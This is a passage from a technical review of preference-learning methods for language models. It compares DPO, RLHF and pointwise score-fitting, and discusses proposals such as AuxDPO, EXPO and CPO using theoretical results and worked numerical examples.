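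Razin and colleagues showed how large the effect can be, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing responses and trained both kinds of reward to prefer agreement. Both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had made the implicit reward prefer disagreement among the paraphrases. This is an extreme case because the training set had only eight responses. The smaller gaps on UltraFeedback are a better guide to ordinary datasets.

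Both studies trained only on pairs, so they do not measure how well an implicit reward fitted to scores generalises. But the proposed cause lies in the log-ratio and should affect pointwise losses too, because these losses also change a response's reward by changing its token probabilities.

One of the theoretical results does require paired responses. Razin and colleagues prove that if responses are one token long and only the network's output layer is trained, the implicit reward ranks unseen tokens no better than chance. The proof relies on the probabilities of unseen tokens cancelling between the preferred and the rejected response. They do not cancel in a pointwise loss, so the ranking of two unseen tokens can change. But the change depends on how likely the tokens already were in the training contexts, not on what they mean, so there is little reason to expect a better ranking.

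If a reward model or test suite can score new responses, a developer using a pointwise method can sample from the current policy and correct its mistakes. If the only data are logged ratings, the developer can instead train an explicit reward model on them first and use it to score new responses.

### Limits of the reward model and the policy

RLHF and DPO can also differ because real models cannot represent every function. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods with unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. How they compare depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy model can represent the optimal policy.

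| Can represent the true reward | Can represent the optimal policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best available policy. DPO instead finds the available policy whose implicit reward best predicts the recorded preferences, which may not be the best one. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises a wrong reward, while DPO avoids this error because it doesn't use a separate reward model. If both are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods perform equally, though DPO with fresh responses can outperform both.

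Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be the limiting factor. A reward model only has to score the finished response, while the optimal policy has to account at each token for how good the reference model's possible continuations are. Even a simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy.

They tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they used a deliberately weak reward model. These results match the theory, but they don't show which case applies to a modern model, because the restrictions are artificial.

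Shi and colleagues analyse only pairs, but part of their argument extends to scores. When a test suite provides the reward, the true reward is known exactly, so RLHF loses nothing through a limited reward model. Training with a pointwise loss on a fixed dataset still trades off errors between targets when the policy cannot match them all, and that trade-off depends on which responses are in the data.

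When trained on fresh responses, the squared-error losses can reach the same solution as RLHF, because their average gradient equals that of the RLHF objective regardless of which policies the model can represent. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO sometimes cannot reach that solution, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to RLHF.

### When data are scarce

Shi and colleagues also analyze small datasets theoretically, using a task with two-token responses in which the true reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. A reward model can use this sparsity, so its squared error with n preference pairs is at most about √(k log d / n). The implicit reward must also include the value of possible second tokens, which generally depends on all d features, so its error is at least about d/n.

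These bounds show an advantage for reward modelling only when n is not too large, because d/n falls faster than the square-root bound as n grows. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, and ignoring constant factors, the bounds cross at about 29,000 pairs. With more pairs than that, the bounds don't show which method is better.

Razin and colleagues object that the result relies on an unusual form of reward model and an estimation method tailored to this reward. Shi and colleagues did find the predicted pattern in an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, where the explicit reward began to outperform DPO's implicit reward as the sample shrank. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but not the specific rates.

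The argument applies to pointwise methods if they learn from a limited number of scores, since the policy still has to represent the more complicated function. But the proof covers only preference pairs, and nobody has established the corresponding rates for scores.

### When improving one response worsens another

Gopalan and colleagues show that a limited policy can get worse even with unlimited, error-free preferences. Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making A more likely makes B less likely.

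Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between A and C. A usually wins, so DPO increases θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. The average reward falls below the reference model's.

In the same example with single scores, when β is large, A's implicit reward is approximately βθ, B's is −βθ and C's is 0, and the per-prompt constant is close to the average reward of 2. The table compares the resulting values of βθ when the data contain only A and C.

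| Training method | βθ | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.5 | Rises |
| DPO on pairs | 1 | Falls |
| Scores with no constant subtracted | 2 | Falls |
| Scores with the correct constant | 0 | Unchanged |

With the correct constant, A's target is zero because its reward is only average, so training does not change the policy. Without the correction, matching moves the policy twice as far in the wrong direction as DPO does. Even with the correct constant, if A's reward were above average but still below B's, training on exact targets for A and C would raise A's probability and lower B's. Avoiding that requires data on B or fresh samples from the policy.

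Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the implicit rewards so the loss can fit preferences the policy cannot represent. They restrict these variables to directions that, for small changes, don't affect the RLHF solution. They report consistent improvements over DPO in language-model tests. The method uses preference pairs, and a version for single scores would still need the per-prompt constant.

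### Explicit Preference Optimization

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, question which policy training should aim for. They define the ideal policy as one whose response probabilities match people's preferences. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the ideal policy writes A 2.7 times as often as B. If the reference model already does this on some prompts, training should preserve its behavior on those prompts and improve it on the others.

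They prove that DPO, IPO and a broad class of related pairwise losses cannot do both. In one of their tests, the ideal probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the reference model already has these probabilities and β is 1, DPO with unlimited preference data would change them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As β approaches zero, DPO puts all the probability on the first response.

But RLHF does this too. Its objective rewards a policy for choosing better responses more often than the reference model does, so optimization can continue past the point where the probabilities match the preferences. The theorem shows that DPO's goal differs from the one Hu and colleagues prefer, but it doesn't show that DPO fails to achieve its own goal. Their goal may be better for questions on which people legitimately differ, but for a mathematics problem, it is usually better to concentrate on the best answer.

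The formal result covers only pairwise losses, but the objection also applies to pointwise losses whose target is the KL-regularised optimum. That optimum matches the reference model on a prompt only if all responses to that prompt have the same reward.

A separate criticism applies only to pairwise data. When each pair has a single label, the policies that minimise the DPO loss don't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. This extends Azar and colleagues' finding that DPO can drive a rejected response's probability to zero. Squared-error losses on scores avoid this problem because their targets are finite and defined relative to the reference model.

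Hu and colleagues propose two replacement losses, both called EXPO. One combines a preference term with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

log( 1 + π(y₂|x)/π(y₁|x) ) + λ KL( π_ref ‖ π ),

where y₁ is the preferred response and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can use unlabelled responses sampled from the reference model, which gives it some control over responses outside the preference data. In the example at the start of this section, it is 0.25 for the optimal policy and 1.46 for the one that writes C 90% of the time.

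The other version uses a squared error to fit the policy's preference for y₁ over y₂ to a weighted average of the human label and the reference model's preference. This loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so, like DPO's, it does not constrain how much probability the policy gives to unseen responses.

In tests with three possible responses, EXPO recovered the ideal probabilities and the earlier methods did not. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with either version of EXPO also had higher win rates on Anthropic's dialogue data than models trained with DPO or IPO. The small tests confirm the theory because they measure the property EXPO was designed to have. The dialogue results are more relevant to practice, but they do not show that this property caused the improvement.

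### Whether DPO equals RLHF only under a condition

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, this requires

log( π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) > −( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )/β.

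The condition fails if the reference model favours the rejected response so strongly that the optimal policy still favours it despite the reward difference.

The formula correctly describes when this happens, but it does not determine whether DPO and RLHF agree. Suppose the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.232, so the condition fails. If raters choose A 73% of the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts, the DPO loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1. This also gives A a probability of 0.232, so DPO and RLHF have the same solution.

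The proof reaches a different conclusion because it changes its assumption about the labels between the two cases. It uses Bradley-Terry probabilities to show that the methods agree when the condition holds. For the case where the condition fails, it assumes that the preferred response wins every time, so the DPO loss can always fall further and the methods disagree. But with such labels, they also disagree when the condition holds. If the reference probabilities were 0.5 and 0.5, DPO would push A towards 1, while RLHF would stop at 0.731. Agreement depends on whether the data reflect the true preference rates, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that DPO's algebra is valid either way.

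DPO's loss on a pair can be low even if the policy still ranks the pair incorrectly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a loss of 0.6 or less guarantees the correct ranking if the reference model does not already favour the rejected response. A loss that low is below the starting value of 0.693, so the policy must have moved towards the preferred response. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, this movement may not be enough to correct the ranking.

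It is less clear how much this matters for long responses. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of UltraFeedback pairs violated their condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. But the difference in log-probability between the two responses had a standard deviation of 47, while the reward term averaged only 0.2. Differences that large can come from length and word choice, and a longer answer can be better even though its exact text is less likely. The violation rate is therefore close to what one would expect if probability and quality were almost unrelated. The large differences in log-probability also count against EXPO's ideal policy, which would have to make long and short answers about equally likely whenever people like them equally.

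Yang and colleagues' proposed method, CPO, requires a larger gap between the two implicit rewards, by an amount proportional to

1/π_ref(y₁|x) + 1/π_ref(y₂|x).

The formula as written is unworkable for long text. A response with a log-probability of −200 would add more than 10⁸⁶ to the required gap, so the upward push would never fade. The experiments may therefore depend on rescaling that the formula leaves out.

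CPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. Its lead over DPO was larger on Arena-Hard, at 32.6% to 28.9%. Yang and colleagues also worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. With a newer judge on AlpacaEval 2, CPO then scored 24% to 28% and DPO 15% to 17%. This suggests that a larger margin helps when the starting model is poor, though the theorem does not explain why.

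The condition has no special role in pointwise fitting, because a squared-error loss with the correct constant has the same optimal policy as RLHF whether or not that policy gives the better response a higher probability. CPO's margin compares two responses, so applying it to a single score requires deciding how much to change each response's probability.
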